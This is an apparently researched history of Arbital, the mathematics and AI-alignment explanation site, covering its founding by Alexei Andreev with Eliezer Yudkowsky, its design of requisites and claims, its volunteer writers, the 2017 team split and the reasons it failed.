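# The people besides Yudkowsky who built, edited and wrote for Arbital

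## How Arbital began and what Andreev built, 2014 to 2015

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult subjects, especially mathematics and AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend. A small team built it between 2015 and 2017 as a mix of wiki, blog and discussion site, hoping to teach concepts better than Wikipedia does. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning. He had founded LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community (a loose network of people who try to reason better and often worry about AI), and he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2016) described itself as a Berkeley nonprofit doing basic research on technical questions about smarter-than-human AI. By 2025 its researchers were also writing about how to slow or stop AI progress (Jack Clark, *Import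 AI 421*).

Alexei Andreev, a programmer, started the company and wrote most of the early code. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined him in 2016, Eric Bruylant looked after the community of writers part time, and volunteers wrote many of the pages. Andreev was winding the company up by January 2018. In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved the public pages to LessWrong, as it explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

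Much of the story of the first year comes from Andreev's memory. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018), published on LessWrong on 30 January 2018, recounts events in chronological order and puts his later judgments in separate "Reflection" paragraphs. Andreev warned that most of the events were at least a year old, that his dates were fuzzy and that a few things might be out of sequence. Rogstad, Zolayvar and Yudkowsky reviewed the text before publication, which makes a gross factual error unlikely, though Andreev spoke only for himself in giving his opinions. Pages that he and Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital in 2015 and 2016 confirm who did what and what the software could do. Andreev's account is the only source for the 2014 refusal, the long design document, the redesign and the private beta.

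### From refusal to start

Andreev came from the games industry. He described his career in *Maximizing your donations via a job*, an essay on the website of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He began programming in 2000, received a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2009, spent about a year and a half at a game company and then ran his own game startup for about a year. He then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and joined another game startup, which a larger company bought ten months later. In November 2012 he began looking for the job where he could do most to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He first considered working for MIRI, then decided he would contribute more by earning a high salary and giving the money to MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. He sent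 his résumé to 78 companies, received 12 offers and seems to have taken Google's. By his own count, he had just under four years of professional programming experience and almost no management experience.

Yudkowsky approached Andreev around the summer of 2014. Andreev understood the proposal only vaguely, as software for mapping out knowledge, something like a giant mind map without the graphics. He looked into earlier attempts and found what he called "a huge graveyard of projects". Most had been hobbies, a few had been serious, and none had succeeded as far as he could tell. He could not see what made Yudkowsky's version different, so he declined. Yudkowsky may have had the earlier failures in mind too. Andreev, who posts as alexei, recalled in the comments under the postmortem that the original name was "Zanaduu", a play on "doomed" and on Xanadu. Xanadu was Ted Nelson's hypertext project,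 which had become a byword for ambitious software that never gets released.

In early January 2015 Andreev was tired of searching for a startup idea, and he thought of this one again. The warning signs remained, but he reasoned that someone with Yudkowsky's track record had probably seen something, and that in the worst case he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. He contacted Yudkowsky, who was still interested, and they began.

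In 2018 Andreev still defended accepting projects from people who are good at thinking them up, but he regretted not having worked to understand the whole vision first. He also came to think that the fallback had misled him. The investor Paul Graham had written that a startup may begin by building for a single user. Andreev agreed, provided that the user uses the product heavily and resembles the users who are supposed to come later. Yudkowsky met neither condition. He left many of the features he had asked for unused, and very few people write explanations as long and intricate as his. The closest group Andreev could name was college textbook authors. He thought that having no idea who the first ten to a hundred users would be was a big mistake for a company that meant to become a consumer business.

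Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev wrote all the code. About a year into the work, Yudkowsky described the same arrangement in Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, an appeal to investors, writing that he filed the requests and Andreev carried them out "instead of strangling me". He added that a single programmer could not finish the project. A reader of the postmortem later asked what Yudkowsky's official role had been, and the reply in the thread was "Advisor". The reply to a follow-up question, whether advisers commonly have such far-reaching control over what a founder does, was "No". Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky could in practice have ended the project at any time.

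### The plan in five parts

Andreev began to grasp the full vision for Arbital only around the summer of 2015, about half a year into building it. The vision covered five problems, which he and Yudkowsky meant to solve roughly in order, with some overlap: explanations, debate, notifications, rating and karma.

Explanations came first because Yudkowsky thought Wikipedia was never designed to provide them. An account of Bayes's rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) that suits a programmer will lose a high-school student, and one that suits the student will bore a mathematician. Wikipedia cannot easily keep several versions, since its readers find a page by searching for the obvious name. *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) describes, with examples, the two main components of Arbital's solution. A *requisite* is a concept that a page either teaches or requires.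 Readers could mark at the foot of a page that they understood it, and the site used this to check whether they were ready for another page. A page on integrals, for example, would require the one on derivatives. A *lens* is an alternative page on the same subject, which readers saw as a tab. The main page on derivatives might use limits and formal notation, while a lens explained the idea with tangents and many pictures. Once there were enough such pages, the software was meant to assemble a reading sequence for each person based on what they already knew.

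The second part, debate, started from the observation that people repeat the same arguments in different parts of the internet. Yudkowsky wanted each argument to happen once, in one place, with its branches laid out and some sign of who believed what. Andreev's list of features included two kinds of vote. Users would give a probability on a page titled, for example, "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", and mark how far they agreed on a page proposing that countries with unstable currencies switch to Bitcoin. The team later built a new version of the site around such pages, which it called *claims*. Little of the rest of this plan existed in the first year. Andreev wrote on the page *fixing online discussion*, which he last updated on 30 January 2016, that Arbital had a basic comment system and that the other features he described there were still to come.

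Notifications were the least ambitious of the five. Readers needed to know about replies in threads they followed and new articles they might like, and writers needed to know about comments and proposed edits.

Rating was harder, because the site had to identify good pages, explanations and comments while people tried to make their own work look better than it was. Andreev thought a real solution might replace Yelp, the review site. Part of that solution was a "like" that readers were meant to keep separate from agreement. For example, he thought a long, well-sourced post that argued humans do not cause global warming and offered a testable alternative hypothesis deserved a like even from a reader who rejected its conclusion.

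Karma meant rating users, deciding what a good rating would let them do, and deciding whether standing in mathematics should count in a field such as art. Arbital's *learning from Wikipedia* explained that Wikipedia has no way of tracking expertise, so disputes over edits go to administrators who may know little about the subject. Arbital would let proven experts help settle them. Karma came last in the plan, although the site depended on contributions from strangers. About a year into the work, Yudkowsky told prospective investors that only selected invitees could comment or edit, because the karma thresholds for managing a crowd did not exist yet. In a comment under the postmortem, he added that his design had always included incentives for people to write, but that nobody had implemented them in time.

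Later in 2015 Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on what Arbital was and why the world needed it. Andreev mentioned it mainly to show how large the project was. He estimated in the comments that the team eventually built about 15 per cent of what the document described, and that specifying that part unambiguously would take about 200 pages. One reader replied that a 55-page specification should not leave people unsure what the project was. Andreev acknowledged that for a long time the project had no good short explanation, which made it hard to interest anyone or decide what to build next.

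### A year of coding

Andreev's program used Go on the server and Angular, a framework for interactive web pages, in the browser. It stored its data in a MySQL database, and authors wrote in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. These were ordinary tools, and Andreev said the difficulty came from the number of features and the ways they depended on each other. He had to keep the code manageable, keep pages loading fast and avoid bugs that users would notice immediately. When he planned a second version in 2017, he replaced all of these components and called the new choices much better.

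Andreev had expected to code for a few months and then show people a *minimum viable product*, the smallest version of a product that can test whether anyone wants it. The date kept slipping as he understood more of what Yudkowsky had in mind. Around April 2015 he showed people what he had. There was not much to look at, so he mostly talked, and they told him it sounded interesting but perhaps not for them. The requests kept coming, most of them for good reasons. He built a system for questions and answers, which he could hardly test because nobody was there to ask or answer. He also built private domains, which let a group have its own closed Arbital at its own address. By August 2016 his public list of features no longer showed the section about them. Neither Andreev nor Yudkowsky was very good at setting priorities until the autumn of 2015, and Andreev guessed that doing it better would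 have sped up development by about a quarter.

Towards the end of the year Greg Schwartz, a user interface designer, went through all the screens with Andreev over a few sessions and simplified them. Another friend helped with fonts and colours. The work took about a month, and users later praised the look of the site. Schwartz had also often urged Andreev to drop features. Andreev later thought Schwartz had been wrong on some specifics but right that the underlying problem was too many features, many of which people were not using.

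At the end of 2015 Andreev launched a private beta for MIRI. He was excited that someone other than Yudkowsky would finally use Arbital, but it took many more months before others at MIRI slowly began to. He later regretted not turning to finding users at that point, for example by pushing to move the Agent Foundations forum, a discussion site for technical alignment research, onto his software. Those users were easy to reach, but he kept to his planned order, which put finishing explanations before starting on debate.

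### The dispute over early users

Throughout 2015 Andreev and Yudkowsky disagreed about when to bring users in. Andreev wanted to build something small quickly and learn from people's reactions. He feared making something nobody else would use, and felt they were "flying blind". Yudkowsky answered that users do not know what they want and cannot give meaningful feedback until they have the product in front of them. He thought a first version had to be the best tool available for some particular task. He later published a retelling of one of their exchanges without naming Andreev, who identified himself as the founder in the postmortem. In the retelling, which Yudkowsky admitted was unfair to the people concerned, he predicts that users will turn down the early version because it is not yet the best way to do what they are trying to do, so their refusal will teach the founder nothing about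 the finished product.

Andreev and Yudkowsky also had a more basic disagreement. Andreev thought they needed users to find out whether they were building things correctly, while Yudkowsky believed he could tell this for himself and bring users in once the product was ready.

The lukewarm reception in April could support either man's view. Andreev thought that much of Arbital's value came from the combination of its parts and that he had failed to explain this, which is close to what Yudkowsky was saying. But Yudkowsky's position included no deadline, so as long as the product was unfinished, no reaction to it could count against the plan.

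Andreev later concluded that he should have made detailed mock-ups. He would have drawn every screen, printed the drawings and shown them to potential users and to Yudkowsky. This would have taken a month or two, and people could have seen the whole design without waiting for the code. He never did it, partly because he disliked making mock-ups and partly because the first version always seemed to be only a month or two away.

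Several readers of the *Arbital postmortem* thought that Andreev could have gone further and tested demand without building anything. One, who had startup experience, listed the project's assumptions and an easy way to test each. To see whether people would write for free, the founders could have asked some to do so before there was a site. To see whether the reading experience was better than what existed, they could have spent a week hand-coding a few fixed pages, without any editing tools. To see whether readers would come back, they could have published one good guide with a newsletter sign-up. The commenter conceded that Arbital's failure did not prove the point, since most startups fail anyway. Andreev replied to a similar criticism that with a working product they could have tried many things, but admitted that they only got to try a few.

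The commenters' tests seem better suited than his mock-ups to detecting what went wrong. A founder can use a drawing to find out whether people like the look of a site, but Arbital needed people to spend evenings writing for it. Even asking them whether they would write would have risked a misleading answer, unless the request was for an actual page. One commenter, whom the team invited to write mathematics in 2016, said he would think about it and then wrote almost nothing. He explained in the thread that he had felt some mild social pressure to sound enthusiastic.

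Yudkowsky commented under the postmortem that the team never completed a version he expected to attract many users, and that he had said so at the time. His claim that he could bring users in once they had such a version was never tested. Andreev thought that building one would have taken a long time, and that it might have been the better path, given how things turned out.

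## The 2016 team and the volunteers who wrote mathematics

Andreev wrote Arbital's code alone for more than a year before Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined him around April 2016. Yudkowsky still decided which features the site needed and how they should work. Arbital's *By Editor*, an index of the site's pages with a name after each title, lists two pages by Rogstad for "Eliezer office hours". The first, dated 19 April, has Zolayvar's notes from the meeting, and the second, dated 7 May, has questions for Yudkowsky.

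Sources differ on whether Rogstad was a founder. A biography on the website of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates applications and recommends grants to donors concerned with humanity's long-term survival, describes him as a co-founder of Arbital.com. It also lists engineering work at Amazon and Microsoft and a degree from Duke University. In the *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev writes that Rogstad joined the team about fifteen months after the start, and elsewhere he writes about the drawbacks of being a single founder.

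A blog post from the time largely reconciles the two. In Arbital's *To math explanations and beyond!* (2016), Andreev announced that in April user @5 had "officially become a co-founder" and user @76 had joined as "our first engineer". He gave no names, but the postmortem mentions only two arrivals that spring, so @5 was almost certainly Rogstad and @76 Zolayvar. So Rogstad received the title of co-founder in 2016. His low user number suggests that he had an early account, but Andreev's description of the project's start in January 2015 includes only himself and Yudkowsky.

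When the new team formed, Arbital's main subject became intuitive explanations of mathematics. Andreev and Yudkowsky most wanted to explain AI safety, but they thought that a site about AI safety alone, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never attract a general readership or win wide acceptance for its content, so they chose mathematics. On its front page, Arbital promised to move on to other subjects later, and cited Wikipedia and MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, as evidence of what a community with a shared mission can produce. People liked the idea when the team described it, but Andreev realised only after some time that they wanted to read such explanations and that almost none of them would write any. By 2018 he thought that AI safety had become respectable enough for a site to start with it.

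### How requisites worked

The enlarged team built a system of requisites, the concepts that pages teach or require, which was one of its biggest features. The software was supposed to use them to build a *path*, which Arbital defined on its help pages as a linear sequence of pages that teaches one concept to one particular user.

The following illustration is invented and much simpler than the real system. Suppose the site has four pages:

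| Page | Requires | Teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | nothing | fractions |
| Odds | fractions | odds |
| Bayes's rule in words | odds | Bayes's rule |
| Bayes's rule in symbols | odds, ability to read algebra | Bayes's rule |

Ann knows only whole-number arithmetic, while Ben knows fractions, odds and algebra. Both want to learn Bayes's rule, which one page teaches in words and another in symbols. Ann cannot read algebra, so the software picks the version in words for her. That page requires odds, and the page on odds requires fractions, so she reads the page on fractions first, then the one on odds, then the one on Bayes's rule. Ben already has everything he needs and reads only the version in symbols. Afterwards both have the same new requisite, and the software can send either of them to any page that requires only Bayes's rule.

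Andreev wrote that the team ended up with many edge cases. He did not list them, but even this small example contains two. Ben qualifies for both versions of the last page, so the software needs a rule for choosing between them. Ann could have learned algebra first and then read the version in symbols, so someone has to decide when a longer route is worth taking.

The team was also unsure what could count as a requisite. Besides concepts, the index includes general skills, such as "Ability to read calculus", and a requisite called "Interest in mathematical foundations in Bayesianism", which readers were told to "want" if they liked extra detail. Requisites therefore covered knowledge, ability and taste. Andreev's *Author's guide to Arbital* (2016) shows another use for them, which is to change the text within a page according to the requisites a reader already has.

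The team had about 30 closely connected pages on which to test all this. Arbital had many more pages, but they were scattered across subjects, and a sequence can adapt to its reader only where several pages cover related topics. Yudkowsky was repeatedly dissatisfied with the results, and the code became "hacky" as the team tried to get the 30 pages to work just right. Andreev later thought that they should have accepted a good-enough version and moved on. He believed that more pages and more authors would have settled many of the team's internal arguments. When LessWrong's developers asked in 2018 which parts of Arbital they could copy, Andreev, under the username alexei, said that requisite-based sequences were hard to build and that basically everything else was modular.

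To show off the system, Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes's rule, and the team spent a few months adjusting features and trying to keep readers from leaving partway through. Many people read the guide and loved it. Andreev could not tell whether the format had helped or whether Yudkowsky was simply a good writer, and he saw no way to show readers the worse experience they would have had without the format. Drossbucket's *Examples first* (2017) criticised the questionnaire and the branching pathways, though the blogger welcomed any attempt to explain mathematics better online. Drossbucket preferred to learn from concrete worked examples. Readers who know the same things can differ in that preference, so a system that mainly tracked knowledge could easily miss it.

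### Bruylant and the rules for writers

Eric Bruylant worked part time on the community that was supposed to supply the missing pages. Andreev wrote in a comment that Bruylant looked after the group chat on Slack and wrote guidelines, and that he had previously worked with the Wikipedia community and other forums. That comment is the only source for his earlier work, but the index confirms that he wrote guidelines. It credits him with pages on how to contribute, what content Arbital wanted, which mathematical topics still needed pages, and how to link to good explanations elsewhere.

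He also wrote the definitions of the site's quality grades. A C-Class page had substantial content but might have gaps or fail to explain its subject clearly to the intended audience. A B-Class page was mostly complete, but reviewers and the target audience had not yet given detailed feedback. An A-Class page was well written and essentially finished. Wikipedia's editors grade articles with the same letters, so Bruylant probably drew on his knowledge of Wikipedia.

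*Arbital math levels* (2016) may be the most useful of the surviving guidelines for a new author. Its listed editors are Eric B, evidently Bruylant, and Joe Zeng, one of the volunteers. It advises authors on writing for readers at different levels. "Math 0" readers know little beyond basic arithmetic, so an author should explain in words, avoid algebra where possible, use pictures or careful descriptions to make any letter variables easier to follow, and keep requisites to a minimum. "Math 3" readers, at the top of the scale, can follow the kind of formulas that professional mathematicians read.

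Andreev's *Style guidelines* (2015) covered matters such as titles and American spelling. Arbital's *Math style guidelines*, which the index credits to the volunteer Dylan Hendrickson, set notation conventions for the whole site, such as including 0 in the natural numbers. These details mattered more on Arbital than on an ordinary blog because the software might place pages by different authors one after another. *The ideal Arbital math page* asked authors to aim for a section of an exceptionally clear and enjoyable textbook, with motivation before details and plenty of concrete examples, and warned them against writing like an encyclopedia or an academic paper.

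The help pages also set out a hierarchy. Trusted users could edit most pages directly. Reviewers checked changes, helped writers improve their pages and assessed quality, while arbiters settled disputes. The team tried organising writers into small projects, each meant to fill in one area. Rogstad proposed a guide to numbers as the first project and outlined another on universal properties, an idea from abstract mathematics. Andreev proposed one on complex numbers.

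### The writers and their pages

The team began recruiting by inviting several people who could explain mathematics well to a writing party. Arbital thanked four guests by user number, along with "a few other folks", and reported snacks, mathematical jokes and a lot of typing. Anyone could also submit a page through the site. Andreev recalled that, at its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular users who wrote a few pages every week. They spent time together on Slack and wanted to write explanations for themselves and their friends.

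The index is the best guide to who wrote what, but it gives only one name for each page. It lists *Arbital math levels* under Bruylant alone, for example, and so omits Zeng. With that caution, these were some of the most active volunteers:

| Writer | Main subjects | Examples of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Stevens | group theory, rings, number systems | the free group; pi is irrational; subtraction for beginners |
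| Jaime Sevilla Molina | logic and computation | Löb's theorem; Gödel's first incompleteness theorem; P vs NP |
| Mark Chimes | category theory, axiom of choice | isomorphism; the history of the axiom of choice |
| Joe Zeng | numbers and sets | cardinality; the infinitude of primes |
| Kevin Clancy | order theory | partially ordered sets; lattices; exercises |
| Michael Cohen | school mathematics | integers; pi; derivative; factorial |
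| Dylan Hendrickson | relations and ordered structures | equivalence relations; the irrationality of the square root of 2 |
| Adele Lopez | algebra | elementary algebra; quotient groups |

Stevens is credited with more than thirty pages, from a proof about free groups to a series on fractions for Math 0 readers, which introduces "anti-apples" when it covers subtraction. Arbital's *By likes*, a ranking of pages by readers' approval, also includes pages by Lopez on vectors and geometric algebra. Others wrote only a few pages. Jason Gross wrote introductions to uncountability, the discovery that some infinities are larger than others, and Andreev showcased that topic in his 2016 blog post. Zack M. Davis wrote about eigenvalues, and Malcolm McCrimmon about binary notation and modular arithmetic. In *What's up with Arbital?*, a progress report posted on LessWrong in 2017, Andreev praised the volunteers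 mildly, saying that the site had ended up with "some decent posts on abstract algebra".

Nate Soares of MIRI wrote more than most of the volunteers. The index lists dozens of pages under his name, including the main ones on groups and several on Bayes's rule, the subject most closely associated with Yudkowsky. His best-known contribution was an introductory guide to logarithms. It seems to have grown out of a planned explanation of information theory, since Andreev described two of its pages in his blog post as work in progress for that explanation.

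Soares explained logarithms through the cost of storing information. On one page he asks why, if a coin is worth $1 as a storage device, a wheel showing one of ten digits is worth more than $3.32 but less than $3.33. A hundred wheels have 10¹⁰⁰ possible settings, more than the 2³³² arrangements of 332 coins but fewer than the 2³³³ arrangements of 333. One wheel is therefore worth between 3.32 and 3.33 coins, and the exact value is the base-2 logarithm of 10, about 3.3219. A reader who follows this finds a logarithm without starting from the definition. Andreev hoped that frequently publishing guides this good would slowly bring in readers, but they took a long time to write, and few people had both the ability and the freedom to write them unpaid.

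Yudkowsky wrote nearly all the pages on AI alignment, but Soares wrote the one on corrigibility, which means that an AI system does not resist its developers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is listed as the author of "Approval-based agents", about an alternative to goal-directed behaviour, and "Scalable AI Control", about getting AI systems to do what people want. Sevilla wrote about the "Löbstacle", which is that an AI relying on formal proofs has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Alex Appel began a page on logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and labelled it incomplete.

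Few people saw most of this work. Andreev did not remember the exact number of readers but put it at around 50 to 200 a day, or 4 to 17 for each of the dozen regular writers. Most of them had been redirected from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes's theorem and had not come for the volunteers' pages on topics like lattices or free groups.

### Why more people did not write

Qiaochu Yuan was apparently the invited writer who had felt obliged to sound enthusiastic, since a reply names him. His comment under the postmortem is the fullest account of why a capable person said no. Yuan found it almost too easy to write for Math StackExchange, a site where people post mathematical questions and vote on the answers. The person asking had already chosen the topic and usually revealed what confused them, and his answers quickly earned thanks and votes. He expected writing for Arbital to be like writing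 for Wikipedia, which had never appealed to him. He would have to choose the subject himself, would not know whom he was helping and would get no credit.

Yuan also disliked both ways of contributing to a long modular explanation. If he wrote a few pages of a sequence, their clarity would depend on other people's pages that he had not checked, and he would have to follow their way of presenting the subject. If he wrote the whole sequence, he would have to keep all the earlier pages in mind while imagining what an unknown reader might misunderstand in the next one. He thought he would have felt differently if someone had asked him to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie.

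This objection concerned a central part of the design. The software could assemble a sequence for each reader only if the pages were small and fitted together, and Yuan did not want to write pages like that. Andreev had noticed the same difficulty, calling modular explanations very hard to write and even harder when they also had to form a coherent sequence.

Yuan's memory may be incomplete. He recalled making only a handful of minor edits, but the index credits him with seven pages, including examples and exercises on groups and short explanations of mathematical notation. He may have forgotten them, or the index may credit him with pages that others mostly wrote. If the index is right, he tried writing for Arbital and stopped, which gives his reasons more weight.

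Andreev replied that he now saw even more clearly how hard collaborative explanation is. Another commenter pointed out that Wikipedia thrives despite having many of the same problems. To explain the difference, people in the thread suggested that Wikipedia had fewer rivals when it began and may have inherited an existing community of wiki users. They also suggested that adding a fact to an encyclopedia article is easier than writing something that teaches, and that readers who spot an error feel an urge to fix it.

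A commenter called Jan, who had helped build the Czech Wikipedia, gave a different explanation. He was its seventh registered user, served as an administrator and on its arbitration committee, and was a founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter. He said that a dedicated community writes Wikipedia, and that the idea that random visitors do is "complete nonsense". In his view, members stay because they work with other committed people, see others improve their edits, and gain responsibility and power as they contribute. Much of his early work was translating documents about community norms and setting up procedures for feedback and disputes. He thought this kind of community design was different from finding users, and he saw an "almost complete lack" of it in Andreev's account.

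Andreev answered that the team had done some, citing Bruylant's part-time work, but he agreed with the criticism overall. Judging by the surviving help pages, Jan seems to have been too harsh about the intention. Arbital had reviewers, arbiters, quality grades and a chat channel, much like the institutions he described. But a rank means little with only a dozen people to recognise it, and the karma system meant to reward good contributors came last in the five-part plan. Andreev had made a similar point in 2017, before this exchange, when he observed that answering a question takes little time and brings instant credit, while writing a wiki page takes a long time and brings much less.

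Some potential writers may not have known they were welcome. Readers of Andreev's 2017 report thought the site was still in closed beta, and one had tried to create an account and failed. Andreev replied that for mathematics the team had approached some forums and many individuals, though not through LessWrong, and that Yudkowsky had promoted the site on Facebook. He admitted that the team had considered opening the site to more people several times, and probably should have done so on one of those occasions.

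Andreev also blamed the team's make-up. Arbital needed good content to attract readers, and readers to attract writers. He later thought the best way to get both would have been to persuade established bloggers to move to Arbital and bring their audiences. That would have required someone working full-time on recruiting and talking to users, and nobody on the team had the experience or the inclination. In the 2017 thread, a reader said that they "could be persuaded" to start writing about set theory and analysis. The reply was "I'm not into persuading people. :)", with encouragement to go ahead anyway. The reader forgot about the offer for a while, then returned to ask where to see what Arbital already had. They were given a link to the full list of mathematics pages, with a warning that it would take a long time to load.

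## The turn to debate, the split and the closing of Arbital

In August 2016 Arbital raised $300,000 in a pre-seed round, the small first investment a startup takes early in its development. About nine people invested. According to the *Arbital postmortem*, most invested because of Yudkowsky, and a few because they knew Andreev. One investor later wrote that they had been more interested in seeing what would happen if someone tried the project than in making a return.

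The company intended to make money, but its strategy was to build something valuable and attract a very large number of users before looking for a source of income. When a reader asked about this in 2018, Andreev replied that they had "definitely planned to make a lot of money", but that the steps from what they were building to any revenue were too indirect and too far off.

Around the time the money arrived, Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar realised that the project was going badly. They depended on Yudkowsky to say which features to build and how, but he was not in the office every day, so they often had to stop and wait for him. When they tried to do something their own way, he frequently overruled them. Andreev thought that Yudkowsky always had a decent reason, but that the staff often had a good argument too. When they did follow Yudkowsky, they could not predict what he would want next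 and soon had to wait again. The team looked for someone who thought like him and could work full time, but found nobody.

The three therefore decided to set the direction themselves and to ask Yudkowsky only about specific points. He had directed the design for about a year and a half. Andreev later concluded that whoever runs a project should never do anything that does not make sense to them, because they cannot explain it, move quickly on it or learn from its failure. He still admired the overall vision and remembered complicated, messy features that had suddenly come together and then seemed obvious.

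### Claims

The team deliberated for about a month, then gave up on a community of mathematical writers and went straight to debate, the second part of the plan. They kept most of the software, remade the home page and turned to local rationalists. This time they drew mock-ups and interviewed users. A few rationalist bloggers offered mild support.

They built the new version around *claims*, pages that each stated one proposition for readers to vote on. Suppose a blogger writes a post about commuting and turns one sentence into a claim, "Most office staff get more done at home". Some readers give it 80 per cent, others 30, and everyone can see the spread. Months later a second blogger, writing about house prices, relies on the same proposition and links to the existing claim. Her readers can see the earlier votes and arguments and add their own. If she had repeated the sentence without linking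 to the claim, her readers would have started the debate again from scratch under her post.

Andreev wrote in the comments on *What's up with Arbital?* that the team had ruled out an argument tree almost from the start because it would be hard to read and laborious to maintain. In such a tree, every assertion branches into arguments for and against, then into rebuttals. The team also considered supporting "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds, but never built it. Andreev called claims "moderately successful".

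One of Andreev's favourite results was a page based on Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander had made 105 predictions for 2017, and the page listed most of them as claims, such as that Assad would remain president of Syria. Readers could enter their own probabilities, and Arbital promised to email them at the end of the year with how they had done. The format suited the predictions well, since each was short and would turn out true or false by a fixed date. Alexander had already done the writing, so readers could take part with a few clicks.

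The team hoped for much more than prediction contests. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, had recently argued that LessWrong's decline had left the community without one central place for discussion. In December 2016, alexei and Eric B (2016) offered Arbital as that place in *Arbital as single conversational locus*. They said the team had three full-time programmers, enough money for at least a year of experiments, and two advisers, Yudkowsky and Salamon. They added that Salamon had played a large part in the team's move towards a successor to LessWrong.

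Arbital's pages differed on whether it was meant to replace LessWrong. alexei and Eric B's "best guess" was that LessWrong would eventually become an archive and Arbital its official replacement, if LessWrong's administrators agreed. In another description of the discussion platform, Arbital said replacing LessWrong was "not an explicit goal", but offered to import its archives if the community wanted to move. Andreev recalled in 2018 that becoming the new LessWrong "wasn't exactly our intention". The December page suggests that at least one person on the team had wanted this more than his recollection implies.

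The team planned to grow slowly, admitting people a few at a time to an experimental community called Arbital Labs. It feared "Eternal September", the decline that sets in when newcomers join a forum faster than its members can teach them its habits. Outsiders could publish their own pages, but these were not guaranteed to appear in the Labs feed. By default, visitors could only propose comments, which the page's author then had to approve. Andreev later admitted that the team had worried about trolls somewhat prematurely.

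This caution worked against the team's aim of gathering scattered arguments in one place. One reader described following a Facebook link to an Arbital post by "Eric", then replying on Facebook because Arbital showed no text box. The site was also slow. Andreev warned that some index pages might take up to 30 seconds to load.

Development also slowed. Once Yudkowsky was no longer in charge of the product, all three staff shared responsibility for it and discussed what to build in minute detail. Andreev said this took them a while to fix. He came to believe that a company needs one person with final responsibility for the product, one for the business and one for the company as a whole. In 2017 he thought the biggest problem was probably that the team could not decide what it wanted people to do on the site.

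### The split in 2017

At the beginning of 2017 Andreev burned out, as he put it, and took a month off. He used the time to think about the project. When he came back, he and the team talked at length about where the company should go.

Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with debate, but Andreev no longer believed in it. He had concluded that most rationalists wanted better online discussion but would not put serious effort into it, just as people had wanted mathematical explanations without wanting to write them. The bloggers he had spoken to did not seem enthusiastic or especially helpful. This upset him, since the community undertook few big projects, though he recognised the same trait in himself. He proposed building a better tool for blogging, which people already did, and working on the quality of discussion once they were using it.

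They considered running both projects in parallel, but in the end Rogstad and Zolayvar left, and Andreev took the company in the new direction alone. Salamon, who had helped steer the project towards the plan that Andreev now wanted to drop, mediated the discussion. Andreev thought it went well, all things considered. This account of the split comes only from him, and he did not explain why Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to keep to the existing plan.

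Oliver Habryka, who later led the rebuilding of LessWrong, also worked briefly at Arbital. He said in the comments on the *Arbital postmortem* that he joined after Andreev went on his break and never spoke to Yudkowsky directly while there. That places his arrival in early 2017. He probably didn't stay long, because by the spring Andreev was describing the next version as his own work.

### Arbital 2.0

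Andreev announced in the spring of 2017 that the new version was "just going to be a damn good blogging platform". Readers of *What's up with Arbital?* were sceptical. One accused him of using the goodwill earned by an ambitious, altruistic project to promote an ordinary commercial one, and asked why he did not admit defeat and build something under another name. Andreev answered that the new platform was the first step back towards the old vision. He said the team had previously tried to work out how people should have truth-seeking conversations, build a site for that and then make it grow. Working out how to have such conversations was very hard, and growth became harder because such a site attracts only people who already care about truth-seeking. He now wanted to build something popular and then improve the discussions on it. Another reader objected that sites that depend on mass adoption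 end up optimising for clicks, and pointed to the troubles of the blogging site Medium. Andreev disagreed but did not explain why.

By 2018 Andreev was describing Arbital 2.0 as "Tumblr for mathematicians". It would have been a social network where each person had a separate channel for each topic. Andreev wanted to post about improvised theatre, scuba diving and AI without sending every post to everyone he knew, as Facebook did. A reader interested only in AI could subscribe to just that channel. A channel could also grow into a community where other people submitted posts.

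He chose mathematicians as the first users because he thought hardly any good blogging software properly supported LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting formulas. He emailed more than 100 mathematical bloggers and received a good number of fairly enthusiastic replies. Most of the bloggers also wrote about other things, so he expected them to start using channels on their own. With the social network in place, he would have returned to the original five-part plan, beginning with explanations. He thought there was a 20 per cent chance that he could succeed by starting instead with people who had topics they could not impose on their Facebook friends.

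Commenters pointed out that both selling points already existed elsewhere. Google Plus, Google's social network, had offered a feature much like channels, called Collections, since 2015, and one reader already ran a blog on free software that handled LaTeX very well. Andreev replied that no existing option was as simple and good-looking as Medium. Bloggers had replied too, but he had already seen people welcome two versions of Arbital and then not write for them. This plan would have required less of bloggers, who would only have had to move a blog they were already writing.

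He never found out whether they would. Around the summer of 2017 he found it very hard to work, and he spent much of his time trying and failing to code. His best guess was that he had burned out again. After struggling on and off for the rest of the year, he accepted that the project did not have enough momentum to succeed. He estimated that the software was 70 per cent finished, and he still thought the approach was likely to work for someone else. Another reason to leave was that a social network no longer obviously helped AI safety. He wrote that if he returned to this kind of work, he would build an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety, though he suspected that the real shortage was of good content and readers.

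### Why Arbital failed

Andreev's main explanation was that almost nobody would do the work. People loved the idea of a debate platform when he described it to them, but he eventually realised that they imagined someone else writing everything while they read some of it and perhaps left a comment. He hesitated to call this a problem because it felt to him like calling gravity a problem. A reader asked how he could conclude this from a site that had invited so few people. Andreev answered that those few were excited about the platform and already spent much of their time blogging, so anyone else would have responded even less.

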